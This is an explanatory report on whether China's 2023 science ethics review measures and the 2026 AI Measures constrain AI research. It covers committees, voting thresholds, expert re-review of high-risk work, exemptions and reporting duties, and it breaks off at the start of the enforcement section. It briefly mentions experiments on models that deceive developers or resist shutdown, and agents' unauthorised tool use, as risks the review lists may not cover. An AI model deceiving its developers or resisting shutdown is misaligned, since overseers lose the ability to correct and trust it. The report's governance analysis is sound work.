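# Do China's 2023 science and technology ethics review measures constrain AI research?

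## What the 2023 Measures are and why their effect is disputed

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or the 2023 Measures, require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to put certain kinds of research through an ethics review before starting it. Ten Chinese bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), issued the rules in autumn 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. The institution's own ethics committee normally does the review. For a short list of high-risk work, a government department also convenes a panel of outside experts to check the committee's conclusion, a step called expert re-review. The rules cover every field of science and name artificial intelligence, along with the life sciences and medicine, as a field where sensitive work requires a committee.

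Ten departments led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) applied this system to AI in the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) (工信部, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, 2026). These 2026 AI Measures took effect on the day they were issued, 20 March 2026. MIIT announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

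The argument that these rules constrain AI research starts from their wording. The duties are mandatory and apply to companies as well as public laboratories. A project leader must apply before work begins, and the committee can refuse the application or later suspend or terminate a project it has approved. Starting without approval is itself a violation. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* calls the 2026 version a "quasi-administrative approval process" and compares it to the regulation of drugs and medical research. Chinese medical ethicists also take the system seriously as regulation. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024) credits the 2023 Measures with establishing who is responsible for review and creating expert re-review for the riskiest work, but says ethics review has yet to become a normative force.

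Sceptics can quote the same document. A company's own committee usually reviews its research, and that committee depends on the company for its staff, offices and budget. The company is also the first to investigate its own violations. The rules contain no fines of their own, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a briefing for European standards bodies, points out that the 2026 version doesn't either. The outside experts have to judge whether the committee took account of China's need to develop technology. MIIT's commentary *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) pairs ethics governance with "high-quality development" of the industry in its title, and presents one exemption from expert re-review as a way to lighten the compliance burden on firms.

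Both sides can accept every fact in the last two paragraphs. They disagree about whether a duty that institutions mostly enforce on themselves, under a policy also meant to help the industry grow, changes what researchers do. The answer depends partly on the Measures' wording and partly on how committees and officials behave.

### Where the rules came from

The 2023 Measures set out procedures for applying principles from earlier documents. In 2021 China's legislature revised the Law on Science and Technology Progress, and the new text called for better ethics rules (顾, 尤 and 郑, 2023, *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun). In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on ethics governance in science (the 2022 Opinions). The Opinions acknowledge that the existing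 system was incomplete, uneven between fields and no longer adequate for the pace of innovation (full text published by the state news agency 新华社, 2022, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》*).

The 2022 Opinions already contain much of the design of the 2023 Measures. They require institutions working in the life sciences, medicine and AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive areas, and the Measures repeat that sentence word for word. The Opinions also call for a list of high-risk activities and for experts to re-check the reviews of those activities. But they give no details that a compliance officer could use, such as how many members a committee needs, how long it has to decide, or what an applicant must submit. *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a second Han Kun commentary (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), makes the same criticism of the ethics documents issued since 2019 as a whole and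 treats the 2023 Measures as the remedy.

MOST published a draft for comment on 4 April 2023. The ten issuing bodies signed the final version on 7 September, and MOST released it on 8 October. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) gives the official purpose as fixing unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms.

Journalists often start earlier, with He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) opens with the case, and Research Professional News gave it as background to the government's approval of a national ethics committee. In the China Daily report *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, Jiang (2023) credits the scandal with raising public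 awareness of ethical risk. Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the 2023 Measures mention the case. It may well have influenced the drafters, but the reasons they gave in the documents are general.

### A low legal rank with high political backing

In Chinese law, the constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, State Council regulations, and the formal rules of individual ministries. Government departments also issue many lower-ranking "normative documents" (规范性文件) to tell others how to carry out the law. These documents can impose procedures, but they cannot create new administrative penalties.

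The 2023 Measures belong to this lowest rank. The ten bodies issued them with a notice, and MOST's website files them among its normative documents, as shown by the source address in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Because a document of this rank could do little else, Article 47 lists violations and leaves the punishment to "laws, administrative regulations, and relevant provisions", which sceptics often read as softness. Whether those other laws supply a real penalty is a separate and more important question.

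"Trial" (试行) means that the issuers expect to revise the text, but compliance is still mandatory. The central duties use the Chinese equivalent of "shall", and the Measures have no expiry date. The 2022 Opinions called for research on ethics legislation for AI and other key fields during the 2021–25 planning period, and for important norms to be written into national law. For AI review, however, the next step was the 2026 AI Measures, another trial document from ministries.

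However, the Measures carry more political weight than their legal rank suggests. The cover notice in 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) states that the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Communist Party body that directs science policy, consented to the rules. The head of a state university, whose career depends on the Party, is unlikely to treat them as advice. It is harder to guess how much that consent matters to a private AI company.

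### Who does what

MOST guides ethics oversight across the country, publishes the list of high-risk work and has the authority to interpret the 2023 Measures. It also runs the national platform where institutions register their committees, but it does not review projects.

Central ministries handle day-to-day supervision of the institutions in their own sectors, and departments designated by each provincial government supervise those in the province. These authorities also organise expert re-review and oversee the investigation of violations, and they may write more detailed rules. For example, in December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau (重庆市科学技术局) issued *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, a guide to review for every research organisation in the municipality.

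The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission has a smaller role than its name suggests. Under the 2022 Opinions, it was to steer and coordinate the whole system, with MOST as its secretariat, and draw up the list of high-risk activities. The 2023 Measures assign the list to MOST, which should hear the Commission's "professional and academic advice" on important matters. They give the Commission no vote on any project and do not create an independent national regulator of research ethics.

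Responsibility for AI ethics has since shifted towards the industry ministry, MIIT. The 2026 AI Measures leave MOST with overall guidance but make MIIT, together with other departments, responsible for governing AI ethics and interpreting the new text. According to SESEC, the issuers now include the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), the central bank and the state planning commission, none of which signed the 2023 Measures. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the military's science and technology committee, which signed in 2023, are no longer among them. MIIT's mandate includes growing the AI industry, so sceptics can cite its lead role as a reason to doubt that oversight will be strict. But MIIT also knows AI companies better than any other ministry, which should help it supervise them.

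### Which research falls within the rules

Article 2 brings four kinds of activity under review:

- research with human participants, including work that uses human biological samples or personal data
- research with laboratory animals
- research that involves neither directly but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
- anything else for which other national rules require an ethics review

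Traditional research ethics mainly covers research on people and animals. China's health authorities had updated their own rules only months before the Measures, and the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023) apply to life-science and medical studies of people, their samples or their data. A team that trains a language model and tests it on benchmarks studies neither people nor animals, so it would have nothing to submit for review under rules of that kind.

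A team training a language model on web text may have to apply for ethics review under Article 2, for either of two reasons. Web text usually contains personal information, and a project that uses personal data is covered even if it has no human participants. A model that can produce persuasive political text at scale might also plausibly pose a risk to public order. This broad scope was deliberate from early on. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* shows that the April 2023 draft already contained the clause on research without human or animal subjects. The official list of high-risk work confirms this, since it includes the development of certain algorithms and automated decision systems whether or not the work involves experiments on people.

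The outer limit of the Measures' scope is unclear because Article 52 defines an "ethical risk" almost circularly, as a risk "identified from an ethical perspective". The Measures presumably cover a system for steering public opinion but not a paper on faster matrix multiplication, and most AI research lies somewhere between the two. Researchers make the first assessment themselves, using a method written by their own institution's committee. If they see no ethical risk in a project, they would see no need to send it for review.

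Chongqing closed this gap on paper by adding a separate entry to its list for activities involving the management, development, supply or use of AI. The national drafters did not do the same in the 2026 AI Measures, which keep the test of possible ethical risk, add human dignity to the interests at stake, and apply the test to AI research and development carried out in China. National rules therefore still don't require review of all AI research.

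### How this differs from the rules on AI services

China's better-known AI rules apply to products. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the country's AI regulation, the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms bind those who use such algorithms to push information to users in China. The provisions on "deep synthesis" (such as AI-generated text, voices and images), in force since January 2023, bind the providers of these services and the firms that give them technical support. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the internet regulator, a procedure known as filing.

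The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, follow the same pattern. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public. A laboratory could train a very capable model, study it and use it internally without being subject to the measures.

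The ethics review system has no such exemption. It applies based on the research activity and its risks, so it can cover an unreleased model as easily as a chatbot with millions of users. The dispute over the 2023 Measures therefore matters more than their modest legal rank suggests. Data protection and security law also apply to research, but among China's AI-related rules, ethics review is the one designed to examine a project's purpose and risks before the work starts. If that review is only paperwork, the rules on AI services cannot make up for it until someone offers the result to the public.

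### Four tests of constraint

A formally binding rule can have no practical effect. Whether it has one depends on the answers to four questions, and each answer can differ between the 2023 Measures as written, the 2026 AI Measures and practice.

1. Does the rule reach the work before it begins? A check that comes only at release leaves the research itself alone.
2. Is the reviewer independent of the people who want the project to go ahead? Independence comes in degrees. A committee with outside members is freer than a manager's signature and less free than a regulator with its own budget.
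3. Can the reviewer stop the work? This takes a formal power to refuse or suspend, and some sign that committees use it. A body that approves everything may be looking at harmless projects, or it may be unable to say no.
4. Does anyone punish evasion? The gene-editing case shows why this needs a test of its own. He Jiankui had forged ethics approval documents, and the review that should have stopped him failed to do so. His punishment, according to Jiang, was three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, for offences that included the forgery and practising medicine without a licence. It came in 2019, after the babies were born.

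## How an institution's own ethics committee reviews an AI project

Suppose that early in 2024, when only the 2023 Measures applied, a food-delivery company wants to build a model that assigns orders to riders and sets their deadlines. Its engineers plan to train the model on two years of riders' location records. The company would have to follow the procedure in Articles 4 to 24 of the Measures.

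### Does the project need a committee?

Article 9 requires research teams to assess the risks of every project, and the result determines whether they have to apply for review. This project uses location records, which are personal data, so Article 2 covers it and the project leader must apply.

The answer would be less clear if the team trained the same model on simulated riders. Article 2 would then cover the project only if it might pose ethical risks, for example because tight deadlines could lead to road accidents. An engineer who is eager to start may not see that risk, and if the team's assessment finds no ethical risk, the Measures don't require anyone to check it before work begins. A mistaken assessment doesn't excuse the team for starting covered work without approval, but the team can be held responsible only if someone notices the mistake.

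An AI developer may not have an ethics committee, because it needs one only if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the Measures do not define. In an October 2023 commentary, Han Kun complained that companies could not tell whether the duty applied to them and called for regulators to clarify when it does. The compliance publisher DataGuidance advises companies to set up a committee rather than argue that their work isn't sensitive.

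Another law firm's guide, Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, leaves out the condition and treats the duty as applying to AI companies generally. It also says that an active committee had become a "vital assessment criterion" for companies that want to register their algorithms, and a cautious company would probably set one up for that commercial reason alone.

Under Article 13, a company without an ethics committee must commission a review in writing from another institution's committee. In the official Chinese text, the same rule applies to researchers who don't belong to any institution.

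### The application and the vote

The project leader's file describes the project's purpose, the research plan, the likely ethical risks and the plans for preventing them or handling an emergency. It also covers the team's experience and ethics training, the project's funding, any conflicts of interest, the origin of the data and how the team will announce its results. The file includes informed consent forms and a written promise to follow the ethics rules. If documents are missing, the committee must list them all at once, so it can't delay a project by requesting them one at a time.

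The committee then normally holds a meeting. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law, people of different genders, and people from outside the company. Members serve terms of up to five years and may serve again. A quorum is five members, who must include the different categories of member, so at least one outsider probably has to attend. The committee can question the applicant and invite advisers, who don't vote.

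Every decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present, so a five-person meeting needs four votes. Under Article 52, exactly two-thirds is enough, so a six-person meeting also needs four.

| Members present | Votes needed for a decision | Votes that can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |

The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a company could appoint just one. Suppose this outsider, a law professor, attends a five-person meeting with four employees of the delivery company. The four employees can approve the rider model over the professor's objection, but if the professor persuades one of them, the project is not approved.

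The same threshold applies to refusals. If three members want to reject the project and two want to approve it, the committee can do neither, and the Measures provide no way to break the deadlock. The voting rule favours caution here, because the company can't start without an approval.

### What the committee looks for

Some criteria in Article 15 apply to all research. A project should have scientific and social value, its risks should be reasonable given its benefits, and its plans for controlling those risks should be workable. Article 15(5) adds criteria for projects that involve data and algorithms:

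- the handling of data complies with national rules on data security and personal information, and the team has suitable plans for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies
- the design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems follow principles such as fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability
- the assessment of ethical risks is reasonable, and the measures to protect users' rights are comprehensive and appropriate

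The Chinese text also requires the algorithms to meet "relevant national requirements" (符合国家有关要求), a phrase missing from CSET's translation. This appears to mean that the committee also checks whether the algorithms comply with China's other rules on algorithms.

A conscientious committee could use these criteria to ask the delivery company whether shorter deadlines cause more accidents, whether a human dispatcher can overrule the model, and whether riders can find out how it sets their deadlines. However, Article 15 contains no measure of fairness and no accident rate above which a committee must refuse a project, so two committees could read the same file and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

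The committee first reviews an AI project as a plan, before the model exists. Some of the model's faults will appear only after the company has paid to train it. The first review can catch an unlawful dataset or a harmful purpose, but it is less suited to catching behaviour that nobody predicted.

### Decisions, appeals and follow-up

Under Article 16, the committee can approve the project, approve it with modifications, ask for modifications and then review it again, or refuse approval. It must specify any changes it wants and give reasons for a refusal.

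The committee generally has 30 calendar days after accepting an application to decide. It can extend this period in special circumstances, with no upper limit, but must state the new deadline. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal in writing to the same committee, which must decide again if the grounds are sufficient. Only the applicant, in this case the company, can appeal, so the riders can't use the procedure to contest an approval.

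After approval, the committee must check on the project, generally at least once every 12 months. It looks at whether the team has followed its plan, whether the safeguards work and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or terminate the project if necessary. This is a significant formal power, and it partly addresses the difficulty of judging a model before it exists.

A company might retrain a delivery model many times in a year, but between checks the committee depends on the project leader to report changes that could affect the risk. So the leader again makes the first judgment about risk, this time after the company has invested in the project.

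### When two members are enough

Under the simplified procedure, the chair picks at least two committee members to decide without a meeting. The committee can use this procedure when a project poses no more than minimal risk, when the team wants to make a minor change to an approved plan, or when it is following up on a project that has not changed much.

The two members must record why the simplified procedure applies, but neither has to be an outsider. They can approve a project but not refuse it, because the case goes to a full meeting if they reach a negative opinion, disagree or have doubts. Either member can also ask for a full meeting.

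A lot depends on "minimal risk", which Article 52 defines as the routine risks of daily life or risks comparable to those of a health check-up. The check-up comparison is easier to apply to a blood test than to an algorithm. The delivery company might argue that its riders already work to algorithmic deadlines, so a new model exposes them only to routine risk. That argument is poor if the new deadlines are shorter, but two employees could accept it.

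### How independent is the committee?

The company controls the committee's membership as well as its resources. The Measures give no outside body a say in who sits on the committee, so a member who wants another term depends on the company for reappointment. Employees on the committee may also expect the project to help their employer, and therefore their own careers.

The measures include some protections for the committee's independence. Article 4 requires the institution to take effective steps to ensure that the committee works independently. The committee must have rules for managing conflicts of interest, and members must withdraw from cases when those rules require it. Article 47 lists interference with a review as a violation, which a committee chair can cite if a senior manager tries to influence a decision.

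These protections work best against a specific conflict of interest, such as when a committee member belongs to the project team. They do much less about the interest all employees share in the company's success. If the committee treated that as a conflict too, it would have to exclude all its internal members.

Medical ethics committees, which Chinese hospitals have run for much longer, face the same problem. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* argues that the independence of internal committees is hard to guarantee because their daily operations depend on the institutions that house them. It favours regional review centres, which Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and other places have explored. The argument is about how biomedical committees are organised, so it doesn't show that AI committees approve bad projects. But the 2023 Measures organise AI committees the same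 way, and a technology company has at least as much money at stake as a hospital.

Members also need to understand what they are reviewing. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, reports that Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, thinks medical ethics committees vary widely in ability. Liu recommended that those without the right specialist hire an independent adviser. An AI committee that lacks technical knowledge has a similar weakness, since it must rely on the applicant to explain the risks.

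### What changed for AI in 2026

If the delivery company applied today, it would follow the 2026 AI Measures, with the 2023 Measures covering anything the newer rules leave out, such as the two-thirds vote. The duty to have a committee still depends on the "sensitive areas" condition in Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures refers back to. The summary in Geopolitechs instead extends the duty to every organisation that develops AI.

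The application file now asks for more technical detail, including how the algorithm works, how the team will test it and who the product is for. The committee must include experts in AI technology and its applications as well as in ethics and law. It focuses on six criteria:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks
- fairness, including the choice of training data and measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨)
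- controllability and trustworthiness, including whether the system copes with extreme conditions and whether users can intervene
- transparency and explainability
- traceable responsibility, with logs covering the data, algorithms and models
- privacy

The second criterion would be awkward for the delivery company. Under the 2023 Measures, a committee could treat the pressure on riders as one aspect of fairness or safety, or overlook it. The committee now has to ask whether the company has taken measures against exploitation, though it still has no numerical standard for judging the answer.

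The 2026 text also slightly changes the possible outcomes of a review, listing approval, a second review after modifications, and refusal. Geopolitechs translates the middle option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese (修改后再审) means the committee reviews the project again. The list is open-ended, so conditional approval may continue in practice. Appeals are faster. An applicant has three working days to object, and the committee has seven to make a new decision if the grounds are sufficient.

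The 2026 quorum rule may weaken the position of outside members. The committee must still include people from other institutions, but the quorum rule refers to the categories in the new Article 10, which names only professional backgrounds. A company could argue that five employees with the right mix of expertise can hold a valid meeting without anyone from outside.

### Review by a service centre

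The biggest addition is the service centre, an outside body that reviews AI projects on commission. Provincial authorities and central ministries supervise these centres and can set them up within existing organisations. A centre must have full-time staff with relevant skills. Developers with no ethics committee, or with one that can't handle the review, apply to a centre instead. In its commentary, MIIT presents the extra services and support for smaller firms as a way to lower compliance costs.

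An outside review centre doesn't depend on one developer for its office and budget, so it should be freer to reject a project than an internal committee, though it may still want the developer's business. The 2026 AI Measures prohibit a centre from doing both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project, but they don't similarly prohibit it from advising a developer and then reviewing that developer's project.

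The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of MIIT, is preparing a centre that will both review AI projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). MIIT also included local centres in a pilot programme scheduled for 1 June to 30 November 2026. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* says the programme directs organisations without a committee to those centres.

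Software may also save overworked committees time, though it can't make them more willing to refuse a project. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes an AI system that checks whether files are complete, identifies risks and drafts review reports. Fudan has calibrated it for basic research and medical AI, and intends it to assist committees rather than replace them.

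### Is this "quasi-administrative approval"?

Geopolitechs bases this description on the procedure, which does resemble applying for a government permit. A developer files an application before starting, waits for a decision within a set period and accepts later checks that can end the project.

The delivery company gets its approval from a committee it set up and pays for, or from a centre it commissioned, whereas a permit would come from a government agency. If the committee or centre rejects the project, the company appeals to the same body. Geopolitechs acknowledges that the system places ethics governance inside organisations but argues that the state keeps ultimate supervisory authority.

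The newsletter's comparison with medical research is therefore better than its comparison with drugs. Hospital committees review medical studies in much the same way, but a company that wants to sell a drug also needs a state regulator's approval. The newsletter's description most closely fits expert re-review, which applies only to work on the high-risk list. For other AI projects, the ethics review rules don't require an official to see the file before work begins.

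## The high-risk list and expert re-review

The list of work that needs expert re-review, or the re-review list, first appeared as an annex to the 2023 Measures. Four of its seven items come from the life sciences: creating new species that could greatly affect people or the environment, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genes of human reproductive cells or early embryos, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological or mental illness. The other three items concern AI. In the official Chinese text, they cover the research and development of:

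- human-machine fusion systems with a fairly strong effect on people's subjective behaviour, emotions, life or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems with the capacity to mobilise public opinion and guide social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where there are risks to safety or personal health

The 2026 AI Measures have a separate list for AI, which contains the same three items with only small wording differences in Geopolitechs' translation. The main change is that MIIT and MOST draw up the AI list with other departments, whereas MOST publishes the 2023 list. These departments can change the AI list without rewriting the Measures.

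"Fusion" is the vaguest term, and neither document defines it. It most naturally describes a machine closely coupled to a person's body, such as a brain implant. It would be a stretch to apply it to a conversation with a companion chatbot, although the chatbot can also strongly affect its user's emotions. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks behind MIIT's pilot programme.

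### From the committee to the panel

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop a system that dispatches ambulances without human approval. The project probably falls under the third AI item on the high-risk list, but Article 5 of the 2023 Measures leaves that decision to the company's own ethics committee. If the committee wrongly decides that the project isn't on the list, the company won't apply for re-review and no panel will meet.

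If the committee recognises that the project is on the high-risk list, it reviews the project in the usual way. A refusal is final, because experts re-review only projects that a committee has approved. They can still stop those projects.

After the committee's approval, the company applies to a government department. Under the 2026 AI Measures, centrally owned state enterprises apply to the relevant national ministry, as do universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies. Everyone else applies to the province, so the Hangzhou company would apply to a department of Zhejiang's provincial government. The company submits the original application file, the committee's opinion and anything else the department requests.

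The department then forms a panel of at least five people, which must include respected specialists in the relevant field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. In the Chinese text, the minimum of five applies to the whole panel, though CSET's translation can give the impression that a panel needs five technical specialists plus the ethicists and lawyers. Members of the company's ethics committee can't take part. Panellists must declare any direct interest in the case and follow the rules on withdrawing from it.

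The panel can only agree or disagree, and either opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its members. This is stricter than the committee's rule, which counts only the members present. A five-person panel needs four votes, so if one expert is absent, the other four must all vote the same way. A three-to-two split produces no opinion, so the company can't start the research.

Under the 2023 Measures, the department should generally reply within 30 days of receiving the application. The 2026 version drops the word "generally". The committee also has 30 days for its own review, so a listed project could wait about two months, or longer if the committee extends its deadline. In a public emergency, the 2023 Measures generally allow 72 hours for both reviews combined.

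The committee must then make the final decision "according to" (根据) the experts' opinion. Neither document explicitly states that a negative opinion binds the committee. However, Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to start listed work without passing both reviews, so in practice the expert panel should have a veto.

Once work begins, the committee must generally check on the project at least every six months, instead of every 12. The expert panel has no continuing role. If the risks change significantly, the project needs a new committee review and another expert re-review, but the government relies on the company to report the change.

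### What the panel judges

The panel reviews the committee's opinion against two tests in Article 29. The opinion must comply with Chinese law, national rules and ethical requirements. It must also assess the project's risks and safeguards reasonably and thoroughly, taking into account the need for technological development and, in CSET's translation, "the actual situation of China's S&T development".

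Sceptics can read that phrase as an instruction to review strategically important work more leniently. If American export controls have left a Chinese laboratory behind its competitors, a panel might accept more risk to help it catch up. But a panel could also use the phrase to reject a project because Chinese researchers don't yet have the tools to control it. The Measures don't specify how to weigh development against safety. They list legal compliance as a separate test, so the need for technology can't excuse an unlawful project.

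The panel can also consider anything else it thinks necessary and require explanations from the researchers, so it could choose to examine the project itself as well as the committee's reasoning. But it doesn't have to test a model, and many listed projects will reach it before there is a model to test. Other Chinese rules also rely on developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Zhang Linghan, an AI governance professor at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on their reporting to the government. Zhang notes that it doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

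Expert re-review is still the most independent check in the system, because the province, not the company, chooses the experts. The province may want its local AI industry to succeed, but it has less at stake in any one project than the developer does.

The 2026 AI Measures allow the department to delegate the re-review to a service centre. This could give panels better technical support, but it could also place the re-review with a body that sells advice to AI companies. MIIT's pilot programme should give provinces some experience of the process, since the programme's tasks include organising expert re-reviews of high-risk AI work, according to GMT8 Press.

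### Does the list cover frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Neither list has a threshold for computing power or general capability, so a laboratory could train the largest model in China without its size triggering expert re-review. Whether a project is listed depends on what the system can do or where people will use it. Neither document gives examples, so the answers below are interpretations of the wording.

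The second AI item probably covers a general-purpose chat model. A model that can write persuasive messages for millions of people could plausibly mobilise opinion and shape social awareness. The item refers to a system's capacity, so the developer can't avoid it just by saying the model is meant to help with homework.

The developer's best counterargument is that almost any language model could then be on the list, including a small one that a student trains in an afternoon. The drafters described the list as covering emerging work that may pose relatively large ethical risks, which suggests they meant something narrower. A committee could reasonably exclude the student's model, but it would struggle to exclude a leading chatbot.

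Whether **an autonomous coding agent** qualifies depends on the setting, because the third item requires both a high degree of autonomy and a setting with risks to safety or personal health. An agent that manages software for a hospital or power grid would probably qualify, while one that fixes bugs in a photo-editing app probably wouldn't.

The difficult case is a general-purpose agent that customers could use for either job. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so a committee could count the risk of a cyberattack. Chinese standards experts already treat agents as a security problem. A 90-page report from TC260, a major standards body, identifies 11 threats, including data leaks and unauthorised tool use, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). But the third item covers systems developed *for* risky settings.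 A company could argue that its agent is for ordinary programming and that customers are responsible for riskier uses.

Suppose a laboratory studying dangerous capabilities, with no product planned, trains a model to find out whether it can help someone design a pathogen. This project needs an ordinary ethics review if it may pose a risk to life and health, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the three AI items. The life-science item on new species covers research on synthesising organisms, whereas this laboratory is only training a model.

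The same goes for an experiment on whether a model will deceive its developers or resist being shut down. Researchers who run it in a sealed test environment can argue that it involves no risky setting of the kind the third item describes. An experiment on mass political persuasion would be different, since the second item covers research and development whether or not a product follows. The list therefore covers influence over public opinion much more clearly than biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

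### The exemption for work under other rules

Article 34 of the 2023 Measures exempts work on the list from expert re-review if the state already regulates it through a measure such as administrative approval and that regulation covers compliance with ethical requirements. This makes sense where officials would otherwise examine the same ethical questions twice.

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures applies the exemption from expert re-review to AI and widens it to cover registration and filing as well as administrative approval. It names deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services as areas where the exemption may apply, and the Chinese text leaves the list open-ended. The clause was already in the August 2025 draft, as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) shows. The exemption removes only the expert re-review,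 so the developer still needs approval from its committee or a service centre.

The exemption could exempt much of what the list's second item covers, because the test in that item is nearly the same as the test for having to file an algorithm. Both depend on influence over public opinion, so the chat models most likely to need a panel are also the most likely to qualify for the exemption. This could involve many services, since the Cyberspace Administration had counted 302 generative AI services that had completed filing by the end of 2024.

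For the exemption to apply, filing must also cover ethics. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) leaves out this condition and describes the exemption as available to any activity that has already met the regulatory requirements in its area. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement.

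The filing rules don't clearly require providers to show an ethics approval either. Article 7 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms requires providers to set up an internal system for ethics review, and the deep synthesis provisions have a similar requirement. But Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, which sets out what a provider must file, doesn't mention an ethics approval. It lists the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment report and the information that the provider plans to publish. A company could therefore set up a review system and complete its filing without showing that it had used the system to review the model in question. Officials may still ask about ethics review in practice, as the law firm Zhong Lun's account of algorithm registration suggests.

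Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the mark "、" means "and" or "or". The Chinese clause requires ethics to be "审批条件、监管内容" ("approval conditions, regulatory content"). CSET's translation of the draft uses "and", while Geopolitechs' translation of the final version uses "or". "Or" seems more likely. Filing isn't formally a government approval, so the reference to filing would be almost useless if ethics had to be a condition of approval. If the mark does mean "or", the general duty to have an ethics review system might be enough for the exemption, even if nobody checks the review of a particular model.

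More importantly, expert re-review is supposed to happen before the research starts, while Article 24 gives a provider ten working days after launching a service to file its algorithm. The generative AI rules also require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, but they don't apply to unreleased models.

There are two ways to apply the exemption to a chatbot that a company has yet to build:

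- The company qualifies only after it has completed the filing. A new model would still need expert re-review, and the exemption would mainly help with later work on a filed service.
- The company qualifies because its planned service will have to go through filing. It could then skip the panel, and officials might not examine the model until its release.

CnTechPost's wording supports the first reading. The Chinese clause fits the second somewhat better, because it refers to areas where the state applies filing and doesn't require the developer to have filed already. If regulators adopt the second reading, the exemption will mean that many chat models get outside scrutiny at release rather than during research. Oddly, a company planning a public chatbot could then skip the panel, while a laboratory building a similar model for internal research would still need one, because it would have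 no service to file.

### Could the system be adapted to frontier risks?

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, was optimistic in its 2023 report *State of AI Safety in China*. The report noted that ethics review applies during research and development, and argued that China could later adapt its existing governance tools to frontier risks, though it wasn't yet using them for that purpose.

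The re-review list would be the easiest place to start. MIIT and MOST could add models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That threshold would suit a review before training, when a laboratory knows roughly how much computing power it will use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Officials have also become more openly concerned about AI's risks. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

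Concordia was more cautious when it assessed the 2026 AI Measures in the same newsletter that spring. It confirmed that committees have to review projects before they proceed and found that the final rules largely follow the draft. But it concluded that the rules' impact will depend on how they are implemented. Two government-linked institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan to write standards for assessing ethical risk, running reviews and choosing qualified reviewers. Those standards could settle whether a committee has to treat a general-purpose agent as work on the high-risk list.

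## Enforcement, compliance in practice and development goals

A company can easily ignore the ethics review rules if nobody outside it knows about its research. Articles 40 to 51 of the 2023 Measures therefore require institutions to report to a national online platform. The articles also specify who investigates violations.

### What the government gets to see

An institution must register its ethics committee within 30 days of setting it up and submit the committee's membership, charter and working rules. It must also register each project on the re-review list within 30 days of approval and submit the research plan and the outcome of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work in the previous year and the progress of its listed projects.

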